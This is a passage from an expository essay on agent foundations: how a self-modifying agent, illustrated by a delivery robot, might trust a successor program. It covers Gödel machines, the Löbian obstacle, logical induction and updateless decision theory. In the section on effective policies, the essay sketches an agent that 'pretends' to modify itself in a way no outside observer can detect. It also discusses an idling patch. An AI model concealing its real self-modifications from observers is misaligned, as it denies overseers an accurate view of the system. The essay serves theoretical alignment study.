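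Coupled beliefs also affect what the agent chooses. Meulemans and colleagues show that such an agent can cooperate with an exact copy of itself in the *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. The agent treats its own choice as evidence of what its copy will choose. This inference is reasonable while both run the same program. If only one of them has installed `new_code`, their long record of acting alike is weak evidence of what they will do next, and the agent has to read the patch.

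## Trusting a successor by proof or by probability

No algorithm can decide for every patch whether it is an improvement, but the robot may find a proof about `new_code` in particular. A valid proof covers every history, including days no test would reach, so it seems a good standard for a change that nobody can undo.

### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a self-rewriting program around this standard. It begins with an ordinary problem solver, which acts in the world (for the robot, this means delivering parcels), and a *proof searcher*, which looks for useful changes to the program's code.

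The searcher reasons from axioms, written in by its designers, that describe what each hardware instruction does, what the initial program is, how the environment may respond, and how rewards and costs add up to utility. The program can contain a description of itself without an infinite regress, for the same reason that a quine can print its own source code. The searcher can lengthen a proof only by adding an axiom, applying a rule of inference to earlier lines, or adding an observation of its own memory, so every step is valid. Schmidhuber allows observations because running a program is sometimes the fastest way to find out what it returns.

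A rewrite happens in this order:

1. The searcher puts a candidate program into a variable called `switchprog`. For the robot, this could be `new_code` with instructions for installing it.
2. It tries out short programs that write proofs, until one of them proves a *target theorem*. This theorem states that at a particular time t1, switching to `switchprog` has a higher expected utility than carrying on with the present program.
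3. A fixed routine checks the form of the theorem and makes sure that t1 has not passed. Finding a proof takes time, and a patch that was worth installing on Monday may be worthless by Friday.
4. The routine then waits for t1 and hands control to `switchprog`, which may rewrite almost everything, including the proof searcher.

The searcher works in rounds and doubles the time limits each round. Within a round, it divides the time among the proof-writing programs according to their weights, and shorter programs usually have larger weights. If a program with a weight of 1/1000 would find a suitable proof in a million steps, the searcher finds one within about four billion steps, not counting cleanup after each attempt. If that program were ten binary digits longer, its weight would be about a thousand times smaller, and the search could take a thousand times as long.

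### In what sense its rewrites are optimal

Schmidhuber's main theorem shows that this machine would not miss a better improvement by installing the first small one it found. This is because the alternative to switching now is to keep searching, and the value of that alternative includes every later switch.

Suppose the robot has 100 days left and earns 8 points a day. Patch A would raise this to 9. If the robot keeps its current code, its searcher will find patch B in ten days, and B earns 12 points a day. If A deletes the searcher, installing A now earns 900 points, while waiting for B earns 80 + 1,080 = 1,160, so the target theorem for A is false. If A leaves the searcher as it is, the robot can install A now and B in ten days, which earns 90 + 1,080 = 1,170, so it should install A.

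Schmidhuber calls such a rewrite globally optimal, but the theorem compares it only with waiting for what this searcher would find, not with the best program that could exist. The theorem also assumes that the axioms are consistent, which isn't enough if some of them are false. For example, axioms stating that a charger never fails may be consistent, yet they could let the robot prove that throwing away its spare battery is useful.

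The machine also ignores every improvement it can't prove useful, even if it has unlimited computing power. With limited power, it also misses improvements whose proofs are too long to find. People install software every day after testing it without proving anything, so it is hard to accept Schmidhuber's defense that people can't do much with an unprovable improvement either. He argues more convincingly that a proof needs to show only which option is better, not how good either one is. For example, it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth the moment it takes to make the change.

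Hegelich, Prenkaj and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension*, emphasise that the machine may replace its axioms only with theorems that follow from them, and may change its utility function only if the change is provably better by the old one. They regard this restriction as a limit on what the machine can become. It also protects the robot, which would have to judge the idler by its own present utility function, as in realistic evaluation.

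Builders of practical systems have mostly given up on proving that a successor can be trusted. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) finds that these systems use statistical checks instead, like the descendants of the Gödel machine that rely on benchmark scores.

### The Vingean principle

One way to prove that `new_code` is safe is to work out each action it will take. But if `decide` could do this with little computation, it could take the same actions itself and would gain little from installing `new_code`. A successor is most useful when it finds actions that `decide` would not have found, and `decide` can't list those in advance.

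Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff proposed the *Vingean principle* in a 2013 paper on agents that build other agents. They named it after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who wrote about how hard it is to foresee what a superhuman intelligence would do. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) gives a version in which an account of trust must allow for cases where one agent can't predict what the other will do. When it can't, its trust must rest on more abstract reasoning about the other agent's properties. MIRI's *New report* (2015) describes the aim as reasoning that stays reliable even if an agent's future versions are far more intelligent than its present one.

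For example, `decide` could check that the robot's motors never start unless `new_code` has found a valid proof that the movement is safe. It can check this by reading the part of the code that controls the motors, without knowing where the robot will go.

Demski and colleagues also say that a property *tiles* when an agent that has it is not motivated to build or become an agent that lacks it. The name comes from tiles that repeat across a floor. A desirable property rarely tiles alone, because the argument that an agent will keep it usually depends on other features of the agent, which have to tile too. For example, if the robot avoids the canal only because it checks proofs, it also has to keep checking proofs.

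### The Löbian obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found that even a very simple property is hard to pass on by proof. Suppose the robot's only requirement is to stay out of the canal. It takes an action only if a formal theory T proves the action is safe. T could be Peano arithmetic with added axioms about streets and motors. If the robot finds no proof, it stands still, which is already known to be safe.

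`new_code` follows the same rule and uses the same theory, but it finds proofs faster and so has more routes to choose from. To install it, `decide` needs a proof in T that whatever `new_code` does will be safe. The reasoning should go like this:

1. `new_code` takes an action only if T proves that the action is safe. `decide` can prove this from the text of `new_code`.
2. If T proves that an action is safe, then it is safe.
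3. So every action that `new_code` takes is safe.

Löb's theorem makes step 2 a problem, even though the robot already relies on T for everything it does. By that theorem, T can prove "if Q is provable in T, then Q" only for sentences Q that it proves anyway. Approving `new_code` this way requires T to prove step 2 for every action, including driving into the canal. T would therefore also prove that driving into the canal is safe.

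The proof of Löb's theorem is short enough to give here. Suppose T proves "if Q is provable, then Q". Let L be a sentence that is equivalent, in T, to "if L is provable, then Q". Such a sentence exists because T can refer to its own sentences. T can then reason as follows:

1. Suppose L is provable. Then "if L is provable, then Q" is provable too, because it is equivalent to L.
2. If L is provable, it is also provable that L is provable, since T can check the proof.
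3. Together, these two results make Q provable.
4. By the initial assumption, Q is then true.
5. This shows that if L is provable, then Q. But that sentence is equivalent to L, so T has now proved L.
6. T can check this proof too, so it proves that L is provable. With step 5, this gives Q.

This difficulty, the *Löbian obstacle*, arises even if `new_code` contains nothing new, so the robot can't use this argument to show that its own actions next week will be safe either. The designers can use it because they are outside the robot and can simply believe that T is correct.

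The Gödel machine doesn't seem to avoid the obstacle. Schmidhuber claims that the proof of a target theorem also shows that the rewrite is good for all later rewrites. So if the new program still contains a proof searcher, the proof has to account for changes the searcher will make because of its own proofs. Even doubling the searcher's speed is harder to justify than it looks, because a faster searcher would also reach any harmful rewrite sooner. The machine could trace the whole search in advance, but that would take about as long as the search itself.

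### A ladder of theories

The robot can avoid the obstacle if its successor uses a weaker theory. Let T0 be an ordinary theory. T1 is T0 plus the axioms that whatever T0 proves is true, T2 extends T1 in the same way, and so on. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent T1 from having these axioms about T0, because the two theories are different.

A robot that uses T10 can approve a successor that uses T9, which can approve one that uses T8:

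```
10 → 9 → 8 → 7 → 6 → 5 → 4 → 3 → 2 → 1 → 0
```

The original robot and its descendants can approve ten successors in this way. The last one uses T0 and can't approve a successor. If the robot updates itself every week, the chain ends after ten weeks.

The robot could start at a much higher level, but the number would still fall to zero. It could also start at the first infinite level, which is above all the finite ones, and approve a successor at any finite level, such as a million or a billion. Once it picks one, the chain has a fixed maximum length. Starting from a higher infinite level doesn't help, since every descending sequence of levels ends after finitely many steps.

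With each step down, the successor can also prove less mathematics. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a tree-shaped monster that grows new ones according to fixed rules. The player eventually wins, whatever moves they make. Peano arithmetic can prove this separately for each height of monster, but it can't prove the general statement that the player wins at every height. The theory one level up can, because it has the axiom that all those separate proofs are correct. If the robot needed the general statement to justify a route, its successor might be unable to justify the same route.

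We could try to build an endless descending sequence of theories, T0, T1, T2 and so on, in which each theory covers the next and all are at least as strong as T, but the simplest version is contradictory. Adding 1 to every index would turn any proof in T0 into a proof in T1, so by covering T1, T0 would also cover itself, and Löb's theorem would apply.

In Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's repair, T0 covers T1, T1 covers T2, and so on, but each theory covers the next only if its own index is not the code number of a proof of a contradiction in set theory. T can check any particular number but can't prove that every number passes this test, which stops T0 from covering itself. If set theory is consistent, every number does pass, so the chain never ends.

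As a side effect, the repair makes T0 prove that set theory contains a contradiction. T0 can prove that its own axioms would be contradictory if every number passed the check. It therefore proves that some number fails, which would mean that set theory is contradictory. A robot that used T0 could approve successors for ever, but it would hold a false belief about mathematics.

### Parametric polymorphism

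Another workaround keeps the same theory for every generation. *Parametric polymorphism* adds a symbol κ to the theory. It stands for a whole number, but no axiom determines which one. For every formula φ, the new theory has this axiom:

```
if  κ > 0  and  T_κ proves φ(κ),  then  φ(κ − 1)
```

The robot can then use T_κ to approve a successor that also uses T_κ. Suppose the robot must stay out of the canal for κ days, starting today. Its successor takes over tomorrow and acts only if T_κ proves that the robot will stay out for κ days starting tomorrow. From this, the axiom lets `decide` conclude only that the robot will stay out for κ − 1 days starting tomorrow. But `decide` itself checks today's action, which adds the missing day. If κ were 7, the successor's proof would cover seven days, `decide` could rely on six of them, and today's check would bring the total back to seven. If κ is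 0, the requirement covers no days and there is nothing to prove.

The successor can use the same argument to approve its own successor. The horizon doesn't shrink from one generation to the next, because each program looks κ days ahead from its own starting day.

We can check that the new axioms are free of contradiction by taking one value of κ at a time. When κ is 0, they require nothing. If the whole theory is true when κ is 6, then everything it proves is also true when κ is 6, which is what the axioms require when κ is 7. Repeating this step shows that the theory is true for every value of κ.

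The drawback is that the robot can use this argument to show only that it will stay out of the canal for κ days, and κ might be 0. It can't show that it will stay out for a year, let alone forever. The designers can see from outside that the argument holds for any particular number of days, but the robot can't use their reasoning. It is also unclear what κ would mean to an agent that had to plan with it.

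Fallenstein and Soares (2014) showed that some proof-based agents can approve successors similar to themselves if their environment is simple enough for them to prove some basic, convenient properties about it. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares 2014) shows that one such environment is a causal graph (a diagram of which events influence which others) with a particular structure.

### The procrastination paradox

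Too much confidence in a successor's proofs can be as bad as too little. Suppose the robot has a parcel with no deadline, and its only goal is that the parcel arrives eventually. It may take an action only if it can prove that the parcel will then arrive. On Monday it can either deliver the parcel or leave it to Tuesday's program, which follows the same rule. If Monday's theory covers Tuesday's, the robot can argue:

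1. Tuesday's program will do only what it has proved will get the parcel delivered.
2. Whatever it proves is true.
3. So the parcel will arrive even if the robot leaves it today.

Tuesday's program can use the same argument to leave the parcel until Wednesday, and so on. Every day the robot has a proof that the parcel will arrive, but the parcel never arrives. Yudkowsky described this *procrastination paradox* in 2013.

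The theories in such a chain may be consistent, but they can't all be correct, because each proves that the parcel will arrive. The repaired ladder with no bottom has this fault. By contrast, a robot that starts at level 10 of the ordinary ladder and moves down one level a day can delay the delivery for at most ten days. At level 0 it can't rely on a successor's proofs, so it has to deliver the parcel itself.

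Parametric polymorphism also prevents endless delay, at least if the robot's goal is to deliver the parcel within κ days. If κ is 0, the parcel has to arrive today. The robot can't prove that κ is larger than 0, so it can't prove that waiting until tomorrow is acceptable, and it delivers the parcel at once.

The same caution is a drawback when waiting is sensible. If the road is closed for most of Monday and clear on Tuesday, the robot should wait. But it can wait only if it can prove, without relying on the proofs of Tuesday's program, that this program will deliver the parcel, which may require predicting the program's actions in detail. The case where κ is 0 is therefore the hardest one for a goal that somebody has to achieve, although it was harmless for staying out of the canal, because an agent that has to avoid something for no days has already succeeded.

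### Whether the obstacle matters elsewhere

Some computer scientists doubted that the Löbian obstacle would affect any realistic machine. In online discussions of the 2013 paper, one critic pointed out that programmers regularly prove facts about software, even though no algorithm can do this for every program. An agent that writes its own successor can also choose a program that is easy to check. It could divide the world's possible states into a few groups, list every possible move between groups, and verify that none leads to the canal. Such a proof is about the code's behavior and makes no reference to the correctness of T.

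Defenders replied that their concern was a program that writes a program that writes another, and so on, and that they had never claimed the obstacle was programs being too hard to check. Nobody can analyse the millionth program line by line today, because its design depends on ideas that nobody has had yet. We would have to argue that it is safe because a safe program approved it, and that the approving program was safe for the same reason. The critic already seems to reason this way when he concludes that a machine is safe if it accepts only changes with proofs of safety, and it would be odd if the machine couldn't do the same.

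The two sides also disagreed about how certain a machine needs to be that a change is safe. If it makes a billion changes and each has an independent one-in-a-billion chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63 per cent. Defenders thought only formal proofs could make the risk of each change small enough. *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* gives a related reason for this kind of research, which is to find designs that behave as intended even in situations the programmers never imagined. The critic answered that ordinary human reasoning doesn't seem to run into Löb's theorem, so other reliable methods may not either.

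The defenders' point about long chains is correct, and checking each program's code doesn't answer it. But it applies to agents that act only on formal proofs, and no one in the discussion could describe a real machine that would face the obstacle. One defender admitted this, explaining that he couldn't describe any generally intelligent machine that works in the real world. Another possible answer is to leave the outermost checking procedure fixed, so that it never needs to approve its own replacement. Such a machine avoids the obstacle but can't improve that procedure.

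### Modifications that carry their own proofs

A robot that can't prove everything about a successor may still be able to prove something useful. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) proposes this approach for *reflective programs*, which can inspect and change themselves while they run. Programmers have been wary of these programs because a change can alter the meaning of the language they are written in, which makes it very hard to prove anything about them.

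Amin proposes requiring a proof for every modification. A person, a search procedure or a language model can supply the change and its proof, and a small checking program, the gate, then accepts or rejects them. Only the gate needs to be reliable, because it will reject a bad proof from an unreliable proposer. Amin thinks the idea has become practical because proof checkers now work on larger programs and language models can write proofs as well as code.

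Her example is a tower of interpreters, in which each level runs the program on the level below. A program can replace the tower's rule for applying a function to its inputs. In this language, `(+ 1 2)` applies the function `+` to 1 and 2 and returns 3. The expression `(2 3 4)` normally has no meaning, because 2 is not a function. With one replacement rule, a number in that position multiplies the numbers after it, so `(2 3 4)` returns 24.

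The gate accepts this change because it comes with a proof that the new rule is a *conservative extension* of the old one, meaning that every program that already worked still gives the same result. The gate rejects another change that doubles every numerical result. No such proof exists for that change, because it would make `(+ 1 2)` return 6.

Amin lists other properties that a gate could require of a modification, such as avoiding unsafe operations, combining only the right types of data, or meeting a written specification. If every accepted modification meets such a condition, the whole system may have a lasting property, such as never crashing.

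These are all properties of programs, and they leave out much of what the robot's owner cares about. A proof could establish that a new multiplication routine returns the same products as the old one, or that a new list of streets contains only streets the owner has approved. A proof that the robot will deliver more parcels next year would also need axioms about traffic, customers and batteries, like those a Gödel machine has about its environment. The choice of property also matters. The patch that makes the robot idle would pass a gate that checks only for crashes, because an idle robot has little opportunity to crash, but it would fail a gate that requires a delivery whenever the battery is full and the road is open.

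The gate in Amin's example checks only how the new rule relates to the old one. It doesn't have to prove that its own logic is correct, so Löb's theorem does not block it. A program can also propose a change to the gate, but the gate one level up has to approve it. As in the ladder of theories, confidence in each gate depends on something above it. Amin leaves open what can be proved about repeated changes of this kind, and which combinations of program and gate can never work.

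### Probabilities in place of proofs

To trust its successor, an agent that assigns probabilities only needs to expect the successor's beliefs to be true often enough, rather than prove that they are always true. According to Demski and colleagues, Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, though he did not show that any probabilistic agent would trust its successors.

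The proof of the theorem fails when we try to repeat it with probabilities. Suppose the robot is certain that if it gives Q a probability of at least 0.9, then Q is true. Let L be the sentence "if the robot gives L a probability of at least 0.95, then Q". To copy step 2 of the proof, a robot that gives L a probability of at least 0.95 would have to be almost certain that it does so. But if it can know its own probabilities only within a small margin, it may be certain only that it gives L at least 0.949. L applies only at 0.95 or above, so the argument stops before reaching Q.

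In the discussion of *Probabilistic Löb theorem*, a reader asked whether such a margin has any justification apart from blocking the theorem. It does, because a robot that knew its own probabilities exactly would contradict itself. If it gave the sentence "the robot gives this sentence a probability below 0.5" a probability of 0.3 and knew this, it would see that the sentence is true and should give it 1. Every other exact value leads to a similar contradiction, like the one the reflective oracle avoided by answering at random.

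Paul Christiano and colleagues proved in 2013 that a margin which can be as small as we like is enough. They showed that there is a way of assigning probabilities to all the sentences of a formal language such that, for any sentence φ and any limits a and b,

```
if  a < P(φ) < b,  then  P( "a < P(φ) < b" ) = 1
```

An agent with these probabilities would be certain that its probability for φ lies between 0.29 and 0.31, and also between 0.299 and 0.301, but it would not know the exact figure. The proof that such probabilities exist, like the one for reflective oracles, uses a fixed-point theorem and doesn't provide a program that computes them. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, a post about the result, says that it does not remove the Löbian obstacle. Removing the obstacle would take a computable version of the result and a demonstration of how a self-modifying agent would use that version.

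### Self-trust in logical inductors

In 2016, *Logical Induction*, by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, gave a computable method, a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical claims and improves them as it has more time to calculate. For example, the program might start with a probability of 0.5 that the millionth digit of π is even, and move to 0 or 1 once it has worked out the digit.

According to an article from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, researchers study logical claims because any claim about what a program will do can be written as a logical sentence. A claim about what `new_code` will output on a given history is one example. Logical sentences are therefore a simple setting for studying an agent that can't work out everything that follows from what it knows.

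A *logical inductor* works like a betting market. A ticket on a sentence pays 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false, and the ticket's current price is the probability the inductor currently assigns to the sentence. The traders are programs that run within a reasonable time limit. The inductor must set its prices so that no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Garrabrant and colleagues show how to compute such prices and derive many other properties from this condition.

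One of these properties is *self-trust*. Write E_n for the inductor's expectation on day n, and choose a later day, f(n). Let "high" be 1 if the probability of φ on that later day is above p, and 0 if it is below. Then, in slightly simplified form,

```
E_n( φ × high )  ≳  p × E_n( high )
```

Here φ counts as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, and ≳ means "at least", apart from an error that shrinks towards zero as n grows. Suppose the inductor now assigns a probability of 0.5 to the claim that it will later give φ a probability above 0.9. It must then assign a probability of at least about 0.45 to the claim that this will happen and φ is true. Its current probability for φ, conditional on later giving φ a probability above 0.9, is therefore at least about 0.9.

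To see why, suppose the price of the combined claim were only 0.30. A trader could buy one ticket on it for 0.30 and sell nine tenths of a ticket on "high" for 0.45, leaving 0.15. If the later probability turns out to be low, both tickets are worthless and the trader keeps the 0.15. If it turns out to be high, the trader owes 0.9 but can now sell the ticket on φ for more than 0.9. The trader gains at least 0.15 either way. If this mispricing kept recurring, the trader's profits would have no limit, so the inductor has to correct it.

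In the full theorem, unlike the simplified formula, "high" rises gradually from 0 to 1 as the later probability passes p, because a sudden jump would bring back the problem of the sentence about its own probability. The theorem also applies to a series of sentences, one for each day, and the error may be large for a long time before it shrinks.

This kind of self-trust is close to van Fraassen's Reflection, but like Dorst's principle, it gives a lower bound instead of an exact match. It also satisfies the Vingean principle, because the inductor can rely on what it will believe on day f(n) without calculating those beliefs, even if f(n) is too far ahead for it to calculate them today.

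But the later probabilities in the theorem come from the same program after it has run for longer. If the robot installs a `new_code` that forecasts differently, the theorem doesn't apply. The trader's profit depended on selling the ticket back at the inductor's own later price, and a different program's probability for φ doesn't set that price.

An inductor could still learn to rely on a different forecaster. If the robot ran the forecaster from `new_code` alongside its own program, and the forecaster kept making better predictions on questions the robot could later check, a trader that followed those predictions would make money and the inductor would have to adjust its prices. Because this trust comes from a record of success, the robot would need to compare the two programs for some time before installing the new one.

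The theorem also covers only beliefs, so it gives the robot no reason to install the idler, however good the patch's forecaster is. Demski and colleagues extend the probabilistic approach from beliefs to choices by sketching tiling theorems for agents that follow updateless decision theory.

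## Decision theories that recommend their own replacement

An agent may expect its later beliefs to be accurate and still want to replace its *decision theory*, the general rule that determines which action it should take given what it believes and values. When the agent uses this theory to choose the program that will act tomorrow, the best choice may be a program that follows a different theory.

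### Three theories and two boxes

*Causal decision theory* values an action by what it would bring about. *Evidential decision theory* values it by what the agent would expect to be true on learning that it had taken the action. *Updateless decision theory* asks what the agent would have wanted to commit itself to before it made its latest observations. With S for a state of the world, A for an action and u for utility, the values are:

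```
causal:      Σ over S of  P( S would hold if I did A ) × u(A, S)
evidential:  Σ over S of  P( S | I do A ) × u(A, S)
updateless:  expected u under the prior, given that my policy is π
```

The causal and evidential theories use the agent's current beliefs each time it acts. Updateless decision theory uses the *prior*, the beliefs the agent had before it observed anything, and in its simplest form it picks a whole policy at once.

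Causal and evidential decision theory recommend different choices in *Newcomb's problem*. Isaacs and Levinstein, in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, describe a version with a very reliable predictor and two boxes. One box contains $1,000. The other is opaque, and the predictor put $1,000,000 in it if it predicted that the agent would take only that box. If it predicted that the agent would take both, it left the opaque box empty.

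Suppose the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, whichever choice the agent makes. An agent that takes one box can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. An agent that takes both can expect 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. Evidential decision theory therefore recommends taking one box. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because the opaque box is already either full or empty. If the probability that it is full is q, taking one box is worth q × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever q is.

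Counterfactual mugging, which Demski and colleagues use to introduce updateless decision theory, separates that theory from causal and evidential decision theory. A perfect predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45. Once the coin has landed heads, paying loses $10, so causal and evidential agents refuse. An updateless agent pays, because it would have committed itself to paying beforehand.

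Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory in 2009. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) presents a closely related theory, in which an agent should treat its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function. If a predictor has computed the same function, choosing an output determines both the agent's action and the prediction.

### The causal agent's successor

Suppose the delivery robot follows causal decision theory. On Monday it learns that a predictor will read its program on Tuesday and fill the boxes, and that the robot will choose on Wednesday. It can install a new program before the predictor arrives.

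The code the robot installs on Monday will cause the prediction on Tuesday. By purely causal reasoning, the robot therefore expects a one-boxing successor to get $990,000 and a two-boxing successor to get $11,000, so it would pay up to $979,000 for the one-boxing patch. If the patch only becomes available on Wednesday morning, the robot won't take it even for free, because the boxes are already full or empty and one-boxing would cost it $1,000.

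The robot hasn't become an evidential agent by installing the patch. Suppose another predictor read its program on Sunday and has already filled a second pair of boxes. Nothing the robot installs on Monday can change what is in them, so the best patch by causal standards looks like this:

```
new_code(problem):
    if the predictor read the program after Monday's installation:
        take one box
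    otherwise:
        take both boxes
```

The Sunday predictor may have foreseen this, since it could work out which patch a causal robot would install. If it is also right 99 per cent of the time, the robot expects $11,000 from Sunday's boxes and $990,000 from Tuesday's, a total of $1,001,000. An agent that takes one box from each predictor expects $1,980,000. The causal robot can calculate these totals too, but it has no causal reason to leave Sunday's $1,000 behind.

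Evidential agents also have a reason to replace themselves if both boxes are transparent. Suppose the predictor fills the large box only if it expects the agent to leave the $1,000 on seeing the large box full. Once an evidential agent sees the million, taking the $1,000 is no longer evidence that the large box is empty, so it takes both. The predictor usually foresees this and leaves the large box empty. Before the prediction, the evidential agent would therefore rather have a successor that leaves the $1,000. An updateless agent needs no such successor because it already follows that policy.

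### Whether self-replacement refutes a theory

A decision theory is *reflectively consistent* if it does not recommend switching to another decision theory. Demski and colleagues say that a theory which does recommend switching is in some sense inconsistent, and that causal decision theory fails this test in Newcomb's problem. In *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski says that the test rules out most existing decision theories.

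Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, defends theories that fail tests of this kind. He discusses the self-interest theory, which tells each person to do whatever will make their own life go best. In one example, a man's car breaks down in the desert at night. He offers a passing driver a large reward, to be paid when they reach his home. But he can't lie convincingly and he never acts against his own interests, so the driver doesn't believe he will pay once he is safe, and leaves him there. He would have been better off as someone who keeps promises even when doing so is worse for him, so the self-interest theory would have told him to become such a person.

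The theory might even recommend that he believe keeping such promises is rational. Parfit calls a theory *self-effacing* if it recommends that people believe another theory instead. He argues that this doesn't make the theory false, because the theory is about which acts are rational and doesn't imply that people who always act rationally will do best. To show that any theory could be self-effacing, he imagines a universe ruled by Satan, who ensures that believing the best theory, whichever it is, has bad effects by that theory's own standards.

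Parfit is less lenient in other cases. Adams (1989), in *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?*, explains that Parfit thinks the self-interest theory, consequentialism and common-sense morality are all self-defeating in some way, but that only common-sense morality fails in its own terms. If all parents follow it perfectly by putting their own children first, every child may end up worse off. By contrast, taking both boxes never *causes* the agent to have less money. Causal decision theory therefore passes Parfit's test, but the test relies on the causal notion of consequences that Newcomb's problem calls into question. *On Indirectly Self-defeating Moral Theories* (2008) disputes Parfit's leniency towards moral theories that defeat their own aims only indirectly.

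In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill draws a distinction like Parfit's. Under what he calls a global version of causal decision theory, we judge both acts and dispositions by their effects. Betraying the other player can then be the right act in a prisoner's dilemma, even though the right sort of person to be is one who cooperates. Similarly, the robot is right to install the one-boxer on Monday, even though this successor makes a $1,000 mistake on Wednesday. On this view, it isn't odd that some people who accept causal decision theory say they wouldn't build a machine that always follows it.

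Defenders of updateless decision theory reply that MacAskill's separation depends on treating every choice as an isolated request for advice. They prefer to define a decision problem as a situation in which we can place any decision procedure and see how well it does. The procedure may be used more than once. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor uses it to make the prediction, and the agent uses it again to choose between the boxes. If we judge procedures by their average results, a one-boxing procedure is better, and no separate question remains about the act.

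Under this definition, some problems also don't make sense for some procedures. In the *smoking lesion* problem, smoking doesn't cause cancer, but a genetic lesion tends to cause both. A causal agent who enjoys smoking will smoke. But if she knows she would smoke with or without the lesion, her smoking isn't evidence about whether she has it, and the statistics about other smokers don't apply to her. We can't put her into the problem with accurate beliefs about herself, so it is unfair to judge her theory by how she does in it.

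The defenders also argue that if a shared purpose is what unites many decisions into one agent, good advice shouldn't set one of those decisions against another. This seems a good objection to MacAskill's view. When Ulysses has himself tied to the mast, his later self will want something different. The Monday and Wednesday robots both want money and can agree about every fact, but under causal decision theory the Monday robot should stop the Wednesday robot from following that theory, so the theory itself creates the conflict. A causal theorist can still answer that the robots face different choices, because only the Monday robot can affect the prediction, and that reasonable advice depends on the available opportunities.

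The updateless view has its own hard cases. In MacAskill's *Bomb*, the agent can take the left box for free or pay $100 for the right one. A predictor that errs once in a trillion trillion times put a bomb in the left box if it predicted that the agent would take the right one. The agent sees the bomb and a note saying that the predictor expected it to take the right box. Functional decision theory recommends taking the left box and burning to death. Its defenders answer that the policy of taking the left box saves $100 in all but one of a trillion trillion cases, and that we shouldn't judge a bet by the one case in which it loses. This is a convincing defense of the policy, but many people will still think that an agent who can see the bomb should pay the $100.

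Causal and evidential decision theory also need less information than updateless decision theory. Evidential decision theory needs only the agent's current beliefs and values, and causal decision theory needs some causal information as well. An updateless agent also needs a prior, and it is unclear what a real agent's prior would be or which mathematical truths it should include.

Reflective consistency is a reasonable test only in worlds that treat agents fairly. Satan could design a universe that makes any given theory recommend its own replacement, so it would be absurd to reject a theory for failing there. Demski and colleagues call a problem *fair* if success depends on the agent's rationality rather than on irrelevant features of the agent. A fair problem can punish agents for walking east, since they can walk in another direction, but not for being written in a particular programming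 language. Newcomb's problem seems fair because the predictor rewards any program that will take one box, however it reaches that decision.

### Effective policies

To prove that an updateless agent has no reason to replace itself, Demski and colleagues need a way to compare agents that modify themselves with agents that don't. In their model, a policy assigns an action to each observation, which includes everything in the agent's memory. Some actions are self-modifications, each with a list of the policy rows it overwrites. Each self-modification also has a harmless lookalike. For example, if the self-modification is to rewire a circuit with a soldering iron, the lookalike is to pretend to do so in a way that no outside observer could detect.

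We can remove a self-modification from a policy by replacing it with its lookalike and writing the changed rows into the policy from the start. For example, suppose the robot's policy contains these rows:

```
patch on offer        ->  install it (sets "battery full" to "idle")
battery full          ->  long round
```

After the replacement, they become:

```
patch on offer        ->  pretend to install it
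battery full          ->  idle
```

Repeating this until no self-modifications are left gives the *effective policy*, which looks the same from outside as the original but never modifies itself. Demski and colleagues have to assume that the process ends and gives only one result. This assumption rules out endless loops and means every modification is certain to work.

They then assume *policy fairness*, which means that two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility. Their first theorem is about UDT 1.1, the version of updateless decision theory that picks the best complete policy. Any policy that modifies the agent has an effective policy that contains no self-modifications and, by fairness, has the same expected utility. A self-modifying policy can therefore never be strictly better than all the others. Everitt and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by assuming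 modification independence.

The theorem allows ties, in which a self-modifying policy is among the best. These ties are harmless because the policy's effective policy is then also among the best, so the agent still does as well as it can, as judged by its own prior.

Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because a single calculation chooses the whole policy. No earlier decision-maker has to trust a later one, even if the agent repeats the calculation each time it acts. The result therefore doesn't show how an agent could trust a successor whose actions it can't predict, which the Vingean principle requires. The calculation is also unrealistic, since a robot with two actions and only a hundred possible observations would have to compare 2^100 policies, or about 10^30.

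### The red and green buttons

In UDT 1.0, Dai's earlier version, an agent that makes an observation considers only the actions available after that observation and picks the one with the highest expected utility under its prior. The agent doesn't choose its responses to other observations at the same time, so it may be uncertain what they will be.

This uncertainty can make it fail to coordinate with itself. Demski and colleagues describe an agent that has to press a red or a green button. The experimenter then erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second time, and asks it to choose again. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. It knows these rules both times.

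Let p be the agent's prior probability of pressing green on the other occasion. Pressing green is worth 10p dollars and pressing red is worth 5(1 − p) dollars, so red is better when p is below one third. If p is 0.2, for example, green is worth $2 and red is worth $4. The agent presses red both times and gets $5, although pressing green both times would have paid $10.

UDT 1.1 avoids this by comparing complete policies. Pressing green both times earns $10, pressing red both times earns $5, and pressing one of each earns nothing. UDT 1.0 would also press green both times if nobody told it which occasion it was on, because a single row of its policy would then cover both.

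An agent that follows UDT 1.0 with p = 0.2 has a good reason to modify itself. If it can press green and also set the other row of its policy to green, it is guaranteed $10, whereas its best ordinary action is worth $4. UDT 1.0 therefore can't be reflectively consistent in every fair problem.

The second theorem of Demski and colleagues excludes such cases by assuming that whenever another policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each of that policy's actions also looks at least as good when the agent considers it separately. The two-button example violates this assumption, because always pressing green is better overall but pressing green looks worse on each occasion.

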